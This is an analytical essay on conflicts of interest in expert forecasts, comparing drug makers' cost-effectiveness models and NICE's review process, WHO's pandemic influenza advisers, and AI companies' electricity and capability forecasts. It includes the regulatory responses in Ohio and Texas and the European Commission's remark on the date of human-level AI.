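In *Exploration of the difference in results of economic submissions*, Chauhan, Miners and Fischer (2007) then looked for the source of the difference by splitting each model into its four components and counting how often the maker's figure was higher than the university group's.

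| Component | Maker's figure higher | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost with the new drug | 9 of 32 | Yes, makers lower |
| Cost with the rival treatment | 14 of 32 | No |
| Benefit of the new drug | 13 of 29 | No |
| Benefit of the rival treatment | 7 of 29 | Yes, makers lower |

The makers assumed that patients would do worse on the alternative than the academics assumed. On the whole, they did not claim more for their own drugs. This assumption has the same effect in the worked example. If patients gain 5.5 QALYs on the new drug and 5.0 on the old one, the difference is 0.5 and the cost is $120,000 per QALY. If the analyst lowers the old drug's figure to 4.7, the cost falls to $75,000 with no change to the new drug's figure. In scenario terms, the makers' advantage came partly from the baseline, and a reviewer who concentrated on the company's claims about its own product would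 have missed this.

Chauhan and colleagues had hoped to trace the differences to particular inputs, such as drug prices or the risk of a disease getting worse. They gave up because the two models in each appraisal were built so differently and were often poorly reported. They compared the number of years each model covered and found no significant difference. They declared that Chauhan's employer received some of its funding from the drug industry's trade association, that Miners had worked for NICE, and that Fischer was on secondment there.

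These paired comparisons show that the result depends on who builds the model, but not who is right. Academics working for a health service could lean the other way, since the service saves money if a drug looks like poor value. Xie and Zhou recommend independent analyses partly because a higher cost per QALY gives the buyer more room to bargain over the price.

Langley (2022), in *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis*, goes much further and would scrap lifetime models altogether. Langley argues that they can be checked only against other models, so nobody can establish how biased any of them is. This is a fair objection to treating the academics' figures as the truth, but a weaker reason to stop comparing models. Officials have to decide whether to buy the drug either way, and comparing models helps them see which assumptions the answer depends on.

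### How England checks company models

NICE later made a cheaper procedure, the single technology appraisal, its standard one. Only the company builds a model. An academic group looks for mistakes in it, checks that the company has followed NICE's rules and reruns the model with other assumptions. A committee reads the company's case and the group's critique and usually issues a draft decision, to which the company can respond with new analyses or a lower price. If NICE recommends the treatment, the NHS must normally start funding it within three months, according to NICE's manual (2022).

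NICE commissions the review groups through public tenders, so the company does not hire its own reviewers (NICE, 2024). Companies do help pay for appraisals. NICE's *Costs* lists the charge for a standard appraisal as £186,100 for a large company in 2024/25 and 2025/26, and a quarter of that for a small one. But companies pay this money to NICE, and paying it does not let them choose a more lenient reviewer.

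Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus (2017), in *The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses*, examined 100 of these appraisals, completed between 2009 and 2014, to see what the reviewers did and whether it mattered. In 93, the reviewers produced at least one new estimate of the cost per QALY, and they averaged more than eight. They corrected clear errors in about a third of the reports. In 89%, they tested judgements where the company's assumption was defensible but another was also reasonable.

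The judgements could matter much more than the errors. In an appraisal of the cancer drug pemetrexed, the company's estimate was £33,732 per QALY. Correcting an arithmetic mistake raised it to £33,817, and addressing all the issues the reviewers had identified raised it to £47,239.

The reviewers' analyses clearly influenced 72% of the committees' draft decisions and 47% of the final ones. Carroll and colleagues counted an analysis as influential only if the committee explicitly cited it in connection with its recommendation. This is firmer evidence than exists for most policy advice, but it does not show how many drugs would have received a different verdict without the review. Companies had estimated a cost below £20,000 per QALY for 33 of the drugs that went through a draft stage. The committees at first accepted a figure that low for only nine of them, and for most of the others they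 found no estimate reliable enough to use.

The committees recommended only 14 of the 81 drugs that had a draft decision, but they eventually approved 72 of the full 100, some with restrictions. In 23 cases the company offered a discount scheme after the draft, and 15 of those decisions became more favourable. The review therefore corrected forecasts and also put pressure on companies to supply better evidence or cut the price.

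The reviewers were not always closer than the company to the final answer. The maker of rivaroxaban, which prevents strokes, estimated its cost at £18,883 per QALY compared with the older drug warfarin. The reviewers ran 21 analyses and got figures as high as £62,568. After more work, the committee settled on a range of £2,870 to £29,500, which included the company's original estimate but not the reviewers' highest.

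More recent figures come from the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), a trade body that collects reports from companies after their appraisals. Its *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025) covers 78 cases in which the committee's preferred figure was clear. In 46 of them (59%), that figure was closer to the reviewers' estimate than to the company's. The share rose from 55% in 2023/24 to 70% in 2024/25. ABPI reads this as a sign that committees are becoming too cautious, but it could equally mean that the reviewers had the better arguments. The companies also chose which appraisals to report, and ABPI has a reason to exaggerate how often they lose the argument, because it wants the rules changed.

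Canadian reviewers have changed companies' estimates even more. *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* covers 73 uses of new cancer drugs. The companies' estimates averaged $134,241 per QALY, while the reviewers' low estimates averaged $166,382 and their high estimates $365,018. In 52 cases, the company's estimate was below the reviewers' low estimate.

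Reviewers also find many plain mistakes. Radeva, Hopkin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models*, checked the records of all 41 appraisals that NICE completed in 2017, and only two had no reported technical errors. The companies had validated every model in some way before submitting it. Eight models had errors serious enough for NICE to mention in its final document, yet NICE recommended all eight drugs. Most of the errors were slips in copying, logic or calculation, which even an author with no stake in the result could make, so an outside check is useful whether or not the author is biased.

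A review of this kind protects the cost-effectiveness estimate but not the threshold it is judged against. In December 2025 the UK government announced that NICE's threshold range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. A drug costing £33,000 per QALY could now fall within the normal range without any change to its model. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* noted that NICE had not formally raised its thresholds since it was founded in 1999. NICE expected to approve three to five more medicines or uses a year because of the increase.

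Ministers also took the power to set the threshold. Many respondents to the government's consultation feared political interference, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026). The department answered that an elected government should decide how much to spend on new treatments. That is reasonable, but it means a company with an unfavourable forecast can try to get the threshold changed instead.

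### Influenza drugs and the World Health Organization

No comparable group of outside reviewers examined in detail the advice that governments received on influenza. In 2004 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines on using vaccines and antivirals in a pandemic. Two new antivirals, which act on the virus itself, had come on the market in 1999: oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, and zanamivir, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sells as Relenza. WHO advised countries to consider how they would ensure a supply, and said that those planning to use antivirals would "need to stockpile in advance" because little was available. Many governments followed the advice.

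Six years later, a journalist at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and another at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism looked into who had written it. Cohen and Carter (2010), in *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”*, reported that all three named authors of the guidelines' annexes had received money from both companies:

- Fred Hayden wrote the annex on antivirals. Roche was paying Hayden for lectures and consultancy when WHO produced and published the guidance, and GSK had done so until 2002.
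- Arnold Monto wrote about vaccines and had declared fees and research support from Roche and GSK.
- Karl Nicholson wrote about the threat from pandemic influenza. Nicholson had received travel money and fees from both companies, but reported no financial relations with Roche after 2001.

The scientists had disclosed these ties. Monto and Nicholson had declared theirs in medical journals. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *WHO swine flu advisors had links to drug companies* (2010) reports that Hayden had mentioned past consultancy for both firms at a press conference. He also told the *BMJ* that participants had filled in declaration forms for the 2002 meeting that led to the guidelines. But WHO published none of this with the guidelines, so a health minister could not have learned of the ties by reading them. When Cohen and Carter asked to see the forms, the office of WHO's director-general,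 Margaret Chan, refused.

Medical Xpress (2010) pointed out that the *BMJ* article offered no direct evidence that the payments had changed the advice. Chan insisted that commercial interests had not entered her decisions "for one second", as quoted in Fierce Pharma's *WHO hits back over H1N1 conflict of interest claims*, but she was talking about the response to the 2009 pandemic, five years after the guidelines. There were also good public health reasons for the 2004 advice. Experts expected vaccines to be scarce in a pandemic, and a country that waited until a pandemic started to buy antivirals would probably have found them sold out. WHO also worded the advice cautiously, telling countries to decide according to their own goals and resources.

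The evidence that the drugs worked was the weaker part of the case for stockpiling. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration had voted 13 to 4 against approving zanamivir, but the agency's managers approved it anyway. Michael Elashoff, a former statistician at the agency, told Cohen and Carter that the managers wanted something on the market in case of a pandemic. Pekka Kurki, who helped to assess oseltamivir for the European regulator, called its effects "clear but not very impressive". The trials had not shown that it prevented serious complications, which are the main reason to fear a pandemic. A Roche-sponsored study, with Hayden among its main authors, claimed that oseltamivir reduced hospital admissions by 60%. The Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, later tried to verify the claim but could not, and in 2010 it was still negotiating for the data it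 needed.

Swine flu, a new strain of the H1N1 virus, tested these plans when it spread around the world in 2009. WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June and estimated that two billion people were likely to catch the virus. The risk researcher Gerd Gigerenzer told Cohen and Carter that there was "no scientific basis" for this figure. The virus had far fewer victims than even WHO's more conservative predictions had suggested. A year later, governments were trying to get out of vaccine contracts, and billions of dollars' worth of Tamiflu and Relenza lay unused in warehouses.

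Preparing for a severe pandemic is like buying insurance. The money will usually be wasted, so an unused stockpile doesn't prove that the forecast was bad. The purchase was a mistake only if a severe pandemic was too unlikely, or the drugs too weak, to justify the price. Nobody could settle in 2004 whether a severe pandemic was likely enough. Better access to trial data could have helped show whether the drugs worked well enough, but this was the question on which independent reviewers had the most difficulty getting information.

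The 2009 declaration raised a further conflict of interest, because it activated vaccine contracts that governments had signed in advance. Chan had taken advice from an emergency committee of 16 people and kept all their names secret except the chair's. WHO said the secrecy protected members from outside influence, but it also prevented outsiders from checking for existing influence. Cohen and Carter found that Monto was a member and had received $3,000 in speaking fees from GSK, a vaccine maker, in 2009.

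WHO commissioned a review of its handling of the pandemic from a committee under Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine. The committee's independence was also open to question, because 13 of its 29 members came from the same WHO roster of experts as the emergency committee. The review committee reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing and that critics had produced no direct evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. But it criticised WHO for keeping the emergency committee's membership secret and for weak procedures for disclosing and managing conflicts of interest.

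Both findings can be right, because an influence that the experts themselves did not notice would leave a committee little direct evidence. The people Cohen and Carter interviewed disagreed about how to deal with such interests beforehand. Nicholson warned that excluding experts with industry ties could deprive WHO of important new information. Barbara Mintzes, a drug policy researcher, proposed that WHO consult these experts but keep them off the committees that make decisions. Fineberg also thought disclosure was not enough when experts give advice meant to influence policy.

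### Where AI differs from medicine

Drugs go through trials, and trial data appear to greatly reduce sponsorship bias in studies of a drug's value. Xie and Zhou found that sponsored studies reported significantly better value than other studies when analysts used models to project costs and benefits, but found no significant difference when analysts worked directly from trial patients' records. They suggest that rules requiring companies to register their trials have helped, while modellers can still choose inputs that suit the sponsor. Only about a tenth of the studies were based on trials, so Xie and Zhou could have missed a modest difference among them.

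An AI developer's statement about what its current model can do resembles a drug trial result, because outsiders with access to the model can repeat the test. The developer's forecast of employment or economic growth in 2035 is closer to the part of a drug study that projects effects beyond the trial. Health economists who disagree about a drug's effects in the tenth year usually have the same measurements from the first year or two. AI forecasters have no such trial to start from, because no one can give advanced AI to one group of countries and withhold it from another to compare the results.

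The size of the bias in drug studies does not carry over to AI forecasts either. Xie and Zhou could calculate it because thousands of authors had answered the same kind of question in the same unit. AI developers' forecasts are few and concern different dates and definitions, so nobody can calculate an odds ratio for them. The drug studies therefore give officials no basis for marking down every developer's forecast by, say, a third.

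A drug maker gives NICE its working model because it needs NICE's approval to reach most patients in England. An AI developer that publishes a scenario on its own initiative needs no such approval, so any outside review of its model would depend on its goodwill or a new law.

The finding about rival treatments is easier to apply to AI forecasts. It suggests that officials should examine a developer's assumptions about the world without its product, or without the policy it favours, as closely as its claims about the product.

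Pandemic planning is a closer match for AI than drug makers' cost models are. Governments had to prepare for a rare event whose severity no trial could establish, and many of the people who understood it best had worked for companies that would profit from the preparations. However, forecasters of human-level AI have no earlier case to study, whereas WHO's planners had past pandemics such as the one in 1918.

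## Electricity forecasts for AI data centres

Power companies have to plan for data centres years ahead. A large gas power station takes about four years to plan, finance and build, and the average overhead transmission line takes more than ten, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*. Much of the planners' information about future demand comes from technology companies that want the power. Forecasts of electricity demand are easier to check than forecasts of human-level AI, because anyone can compare them with metered consumption a few years later. One famous forecast of computers' electricity use has already proved wrong.

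### The coal-funded internet forecast of 1999

In May 1999 the consultant Mark Mills published *The Internet Begins with Coal*, a report for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of the coal supplier Western Fuels Association. Mills was the society's science adviser. He estimated that the internet used 8% of US electricity and that computing of all kinds used 13%. In a *Forbes* article that month, Mills and Peter Huber wrote that half of the electric grid would probably be powering the "digital-Internet economy" within a decade. The article, as reproduced in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999), does not mention the society. Mills told Lovins, an energy analyst who doubted the figures, that the society had sponsored "one aspect" of the research.

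The estimate reached Congress in February 2000, when Mills told a House subcommittee that rising demand for electricity was on a "collision course" with policies inspired by the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, because those policies aimed to cut coal use.

By then the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had asked Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre in California, to examine Mills's estimate that the internet used 295 terawatt-hours of electricity a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) went through the estimate item by item in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*. Five items made up 242 terawatt-hours of the total.

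| Item | Mills, TWh a year | Laboratory, TWh a year | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | About 19 kilowatts each with cooling, not 250 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Mills had counted websites, and one server hosts several |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | A phone company's own figure for electricity per minute of calls |
| Office computers | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts each with accessories, not 1,000 |
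| Home computers | 31 | 5 | 200 watts again, and seven hours online a week, not 12 |

Overall, the laboratory cut the estimate by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1% of US electricity. Koomey (2000) reported in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* that manufacturing and using all office, telephone and network equipment took about 3%, compared with Mills's figure of 13%.

Mills answered that the 8% was a ballpark figure, like estimating the crowd in a stadium from the number of hot dogs sold. Rough estimates can have large errors, but the errors should fall in both directions, and Koomey found that all of Mills's large errors made consumption look higher. Koomey called them "willful", but their direction doesn't prove this, since someone who sincerely believed in the digital boom might have made the same choices. The EPA, which paid for the rebuttal, had its own interests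 because it regulated pollution from coal plants and promoted efficient computers. However, several of the corrections rested on measurements that anyone with a power meter could repeat.

The laboratory's memo did not address Mills's forecast that computing would use half of US electricity by 2009, which proved badly wrong. US electricity demand stayed nearly flat for almost two decades. Koomey (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, a guide for regulators written with the energy group GridLab, puts data centres' share of US electricity at about 2% in 2020 and 4.4% in 2023. All computing used about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024.

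### What AI developers asked the White House for

AI developers now forecast their own power needs. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, when it thought powerful AI might already exist (Anthropic, 2025). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic proposed that the government set a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027. It also asked for faster permits for power lines and data centres, and warned that developers might otherwise have to move work overseas.

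The submission's five-gigawatt figure is a forecast, while its 50-gigawatt figure is a target that others would have to meet. Ten five-gigawatt training clusters would need 50 gigawatts, but the submission doesn't make that calculation or give a figure for the power needed to run finished models. The warning about moving overseas serves as the baseline and makes doing nothing look like a loss to foreign rivals. Anthropic may well have believed all of this, but it also stood to gain from cheap and plentiful power, and it would have owed nothing if the country had built 50 gigawatts and the industry had needed only 20.

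The government published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. In a statement that day, Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, and it welcomed the promise of quicker permits for data centres and energy projects. It did not list the 50-gigawatt target among the ideas the plan had adopted. Even the match on permits is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the plan, because Anthropic had praised the administration in its submission for prioritising energy supply from its first day.

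OpenAI's larger request came too late to affect the plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked the same White House office in October 2025 to aim for 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, to cover ordinary growth and the replacement of old plants as well as AI. Lehane argued that the United States had to close an "electron gap" with China, which had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 while the United States added 51, "or 12%". In context the 12% reads as America's share of global growth, but it is 51 divided by 429. The memo also allows the government to reuse its contents in policy documents without attribution, so readers of a later policy could not tell from its text whether a figure came from OpenAI.

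Nobody yet knows whether 50 gigawatts was too much. JP Morgan found in May 2026 that builders had not started work on more than 60% of the data centre capacity planned for completion in 2027, according to RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*. That could mean companies had exaggerated their needs, but it could equally mean they lacked the power Anthropic had asked for.

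### How one project becomes several

Utilities, the companies that supply electricity to a district, build their forecasts largely from connection requests, not national targets. A company that wants to connect a data centre applies to the local utility and joins a queue. If it asks for 100 megawatts in 2030, the utility may add that amount to its forecast for that year. Some applicants are AI developers or large technology companies, but others have no customer or financing yet. In Texas, a company could join the queue by filling in an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*.

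Many of these projects collapse, and many that survive use less power than they requested. A builder may apply to several utilities and choose whichever is quickest or cheapest. Levy (2025), in *Some consumers are paying to power data centers that don’t exist yet*, reported that builders often keep their other applications secret for competitive reasons, so one project can enter several utilities' forecasts. The consultancy London Economics International (2025) found an "inherent bias" in forecasts of data centre demand and attributed it to these practices. Utilities have limited reason to correct this bias, since US regulators generally let them earn a return on what they build.

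Suppose a company wants to build one 500-megawatt data centre and proposes it to five utilities. Because many projects fail, each utility includes only half of the capacity, or 250 megawatts, in its forecast. Together, the five forecasts still contain 1,250 megawatts, two and a half times the size of the project.

If the company is certain to build somewhere, each utility should count a fifth of the project, or 100 megawatts. If there is only a 50% chance that it will build at all, each should count 50 megawatts. When all the sites are equally likely, the right share is the probability that the project is built, divided by the number of utilities approached. A utility can estimate the probability from past experience, but only the company knows how many utilities it has approached.

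Utilities try to filter the requests. AEP, which owns utilities in several states, says it started with roughly 35 gigawatts of requests in Ohio. It kept only customers who controlled their land and were ready to sign, then counted 60% of the power they requested, because that was the minimum share customers in Ohio and Indiana had to pay for at the time. These steps remove speculators who have no site, but they would not exclude a rich company that holds land in three states and intends to use only one of the plots.

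In May 2026, Georgia Power's unfiltered list of possible large customers added up to more than 68 gigawatts by 2032, about four times the record demand on its whole system. RMI notes that more than 60 of those gigawatts came from early-stage projects with no binding commitment.

### Ohio makes applicants pay

In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ordered AEP Ohio, the utility that serves the area around Columbus, to create separate terms for data centres. The order adopted a settlement between the utility, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others (PUCO 2025). Data centre companies would have to sign long contracts and pay for at least 85% of the energy they predicted they would use, according to the radio station WYSU (2025). A company that asked for 500 megawatts and used 250 would pay for 425. Applicants also had to pay for an engineering study, show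 that they could afford the project and accept a fee for leaving early.

Before these terms, companies had requested about 30,000 megawatts, roughly three times AEP Ohio's usual peak demand. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports that requests fell 57%, to 13,022.7 megawatts at 36 sites, when companies had to pay for a study. By February 2026, after seeing the contracts, companies had signed for 5,642 megawatts, less than a fifth of what they first requested.

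Some of the four-fifths of demand that disappeared may have been real projects that companies took to states with easier terms. The industry had objected to being singled out, and the new terms could have shrunk the queue by driving away honest customers as well as speculators. AEP Ohio had also signed contracts for 12,219 megawatts before the new terms, so it still expects almost 18,000 megawatts of data centres by 2035, far more than all its customers use today.

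The president of the state manufacturers' association said that AEP had given the original 30,000-megawatt figure to the media but had never used it for planning, and had not reduced its real forecast, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). Manufacturers also have an interest, as they buy power from the same grid and are challenging the terms in court. Later evidence contradicts his claim that AEP had not reduced its forecast. RMI reports that AEP Ohio's forecast of total demand in 2030 fell by about a third after the new terms took effect. Similar terms in Indiana cut another AEP utility's forecast by about half.

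The Ohio regulator made it expensive for companies to exaggerate their electricity needs and let them decide what to sign, since they knew their own plans. It therefore did not have to judge whether any applicant was sincere. Anthropic and OpenAI risked no such cost with the targets they sent to the White House.

### Texas makes applicants disclose

In 2024, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, told lawmakers that peak demand could nearly double by 2030. The lawmakers found that state regulators had no way to check this forecast. In 2025 they passed Senate Bill 6, which requires data centre builders to disclose whether they have requested power elsewhere in Texas. This helps utilities identify duplicate requests within the state, but not requests for the same project in other states.

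The law also required regulators to set a financial test. Their draft rule, published in March 2026, covers new customers that need 75 megawatts or more, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. The National Law Review reports that applicants would post $50,000 per megawatt and lose 80% of the balance if they withdrew. Under those terms, the 500-megawatt project would need a $25 million deposit at each utility. Applying to five Texas utilities would tie up $125 million, and withdrawing four of the applications would cost $80 million.

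Interconnection requests in Texas had still reached an estimated 474 gigawatts by August 2026 (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), nearly three times the growth in peak demand that utilities forecast for the entire country by 2030. Most applicants expected to be operating by 2030, according to ERCOT data reported by the trade publication Utility Dive. The rule was still a draft in March, so the size of the queue is weak evidence of whether disclosure and deposits work once they are in force.

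On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue and paused new connections until it was finished. Projects that fail to disclose their owners and finances could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT set out to survey more than 400 data centres (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). It aimed to finish by December, and officials said the pause could affect its next long-term forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

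ERCOT had meanwhile used an easier check, comparing earlier requests in its own records with what happened. It found that large customers due to connect between 2022 and 2024 were about 220 days late on average, and that data centres used only about half the power they had asked for. ERCOT now assumes a delay of 180 days and counts half of what contracted customers request. RMI reports that ERCOT's adjusted forecast for 2030 contains 37% of the total requested. The correction may not suit the next data centres, which are much larger, but ERCOT can update it as they open.

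### The cost of building too little

This growth is real, unlike Mills's. US electricity use has risen by more than 4% since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than in the previous 15 years combined. By Koomey's figures, the share going to data centres more than doubled in three years. CenterPoint, a Texas utility, expects demand on its system to grow by 50% by the end of 2029, largely because of data centres (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*). The head of PPL, which owns a Pennsylvania utility, told analysts that the "near-term risk of overbuilding generation simply does not exist". Both companies were speaking to investors, who welcome growth, but PPL says that contracts worth tens of millions of dollars back the projects in its forecast.

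Forecasting too little demand can do serious harm. In August 2020, when a heatwave pushed California's demand above planners' targets, grid operators ordered blackouts that affected nearly half a million people. Builders can finish a data centre in about a year, according to Canary Media's *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand*, so a utility that waits for proof of demand may finish the power station several years late.

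Customers can pay for an overestimate of demand for decades. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, forecasters in the Pacific Northwest assumed that demand would keep growing by 7% a year, as it had for 20 years, though no technology company had inflated their forecast. The Washington Public Power Supply System began five nuclear plants to meet the expected demand, finished one, and in 1983 announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion in bonds. Some customers are still paying for the abandoned reactors, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

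Forecasting too much demand also hurts different people from forecasting too little. If a utility builds too much, its other customers may pay for the surplus. If it builds too little, it can make new data centres wait, or connect them on condition that they cut their use when power is short. Lehane says that OpenAI designs its data centres to make such cuts. Households then face less risk of a blackout, and more of the harm from a low forecast falls on the companies that wanted the power.

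According to Canary Media, the consultancy Grid Strategies compared utilities' forecasts with other evidence, such as technological bottlenecks in the industry, and found that the forecasts might overstate data centre demand by as much as 40%. RMI puts the possible excess at 25 gigawatts by 2030. Building for that excess would mean many unneeded power stations, but the error would be much smaller than the eightfold one of 1999, and demand would still grow very rapidly.

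Some data centre companies want stricter checks. The Data Center Coalition, which represents Google and Meta among others, has urged regulators to find out which projects are commercially ready. This is in its members' interest, because a company with money and a site gets connected to the grid sooner when speculators leave the queue.

In the 2026 guide, Koomey advises regulators to examine the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth and to check striking statistics for themselves before repeating them. He warns that deposits cannot resolve uncertainty about how much computing people will want or how efficient future machines will be. Koomey also has industry ties. NVIDIA paid for an earlier guide he co-wrote, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025). That guide discloses that AMD, Amazon and Microsoft were funding his other work on data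 centres. It is unclear which way those ties would push him, because such companies want enough electricity for their products but do not want the public to blame them for rising bills.

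## AI company dates in a European Commission budget speech

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, spoke at the EU's annual budget conference on 20 May 2025. She said that during the last budget talks, in 2019 and 2020, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and that the Commission now expected it "already next year". *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025) gives no source for either date. Officials in Washington, by contrast, could see that Anthropic and OpenAI had written the power targets in front of them.

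The AI forecast was a small part of von der Leyen's argument that the EU needs a more flexible budget because the future is hard to predict. The EU commits 90% of its long-term budget at the outset and can move around less than 4% later. She gave AI and natural disasters as examples of things nobody can plan for, and added that it was impossible to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget.

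### The document request and the scientists' letter

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind the sentence and waited about three months for an answer. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited professional knowledge and scientific literature, and named four people. Three were company heads: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montréal.

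Von der Leyen's speechwriters may not have read any of this in May. A link in the Commission's reply appeared to come from ChatGPT, and ICCL complained about it to the European Ombudsman, as RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reported. The Commission answered that its staff use AI under human oversight. The link could mean that an official looked for support only after the request arrived, in which case the list is a justification rather than a record of what the Commission relied on.

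On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists published an open letter to von der Leyen, and more than 200 had signed it within days. The letter's opening, as posted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025), called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The signatories wanted her to retract the sentence, examine companies' marketing claims carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence.

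In that opening, the signatories described the three executives as the basis for the sentence and left out Bengio, who does not run an AI company. Omitting him makes the Commission's sourcing look more one-sided than it was. How much he supports the Commission's position depends on what he had said about dates, but neither L'Indipendente nor *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) quotes him.

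A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was "not predicting human-level AI next year" and was only observing that progress had outpaced older forecasts. The spokesperson told RTÉ for *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios". But in May von der Leyen had given a single dated forecast, "We expect this to happen already next year", which the Commission recharacterized once people began to object.

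### What the executives had said and what they sold

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to AI models, and NVIDIA sells the chips that run them. All three gain in different ways when governments believe that much more capable AI is close. Six weeks before the speech, the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) had proposed "gigafactories", data centres with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors each, compared with up to 25,000 at the best existing EU sites. A chip maker would profit from supplying them even if human-level AI never arrives. Anthropic and OpenAI have a less obvious interest in them, because the Commission wanted the gigafactories partly so that Europe could train its own models.

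Huang's best-known estimate doesn't support von der Leyen's date. At Stanford University in 2024, he guessed that within five years AI would do well on any test people could devise, according to Verdict. That points to about 2029. TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* also quotes him as saying the date would vary "depending on how you define thinking like a human".

Altman has gone further and been less precise, declaring that "we are now in the singularity", a term for the point at which machines improve so fast that people can no longer foresee the results. It is hard to say what evidence could prove him wrong. The German AI researcher Andreas Dengel objects to this picture in *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity* and warns against the hype around it.

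The Commission may have used other remarks by both men. Either way, an official who counted all three executives as supporting the 2026 date would have overcounted. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025, a few weeks after the speech, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says.

Amodei's company had given the clearest date. In March 2025, in the same submission in which it asked the White House for 50 gigawatts of power, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. It listed four properties that such a system would have:

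1. It matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
2. It can use every interface open to a person doing digital work, which covers text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet.
3. It can reason through complex tasks by itself for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a very capable employee would.
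4. It can act on the physical world by controlling laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Anthropic gave no probability, but its forecast is still far better than von der Leyen's because readers can argue in 2027 about whether each item on its list came true.

The date also supported Anthropic's requests, because if powerful AI was under two years away, the government had to act quickly on the six areas in the submission. Two of the requests, more electricity and faster adoption of AI by government agencies, would have helped Anthropic's business directly. Tighter controls on chip exports would have held back Chinese competitors. Government testing of models for security risks would have burdened Anthropic as well as others, so the requests were not purely self-interested.

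### Did the date change a budget?

In July 2025 the Commission proposed a €2 trillion budget for 2028 to 2034, which von der Leyen called "more flexible" in her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. Euronews (2025) reported that the case for flexibility rested on unforeseen crises. The EU institutions were still discussing the proposal in September 2026, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, so there was no adopted budget that the date in the speech could have changed.

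The argument for flexibility didn't depend on the date either. Whether AI approaches human reasoning in 2026, 2029 or 2033, the change would come before the budget ends in 2034, and a budget fixed in advance would fail to allow for it. The example would stop supporting the argument only if the date fell well after 2034. Von der Leyen could have said "possibly within the next budget" and made the same point without relying on anyone's date. The Commission did have its own interest in a dramatic example, since committing less money in advance leaves it more discretion.

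The gigafactories are a more likely case of AI company influence. In the action plan, the Commission said it expected the next generation of leading models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", meaning AI that matches human capabilities across diverse tasks. It cited no source for this, and then argued that Europe needed much more computing power. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) treats the passage as proof that executives' speculation had entered policy. Kris Shrishak works for ICCL and signed the letter.

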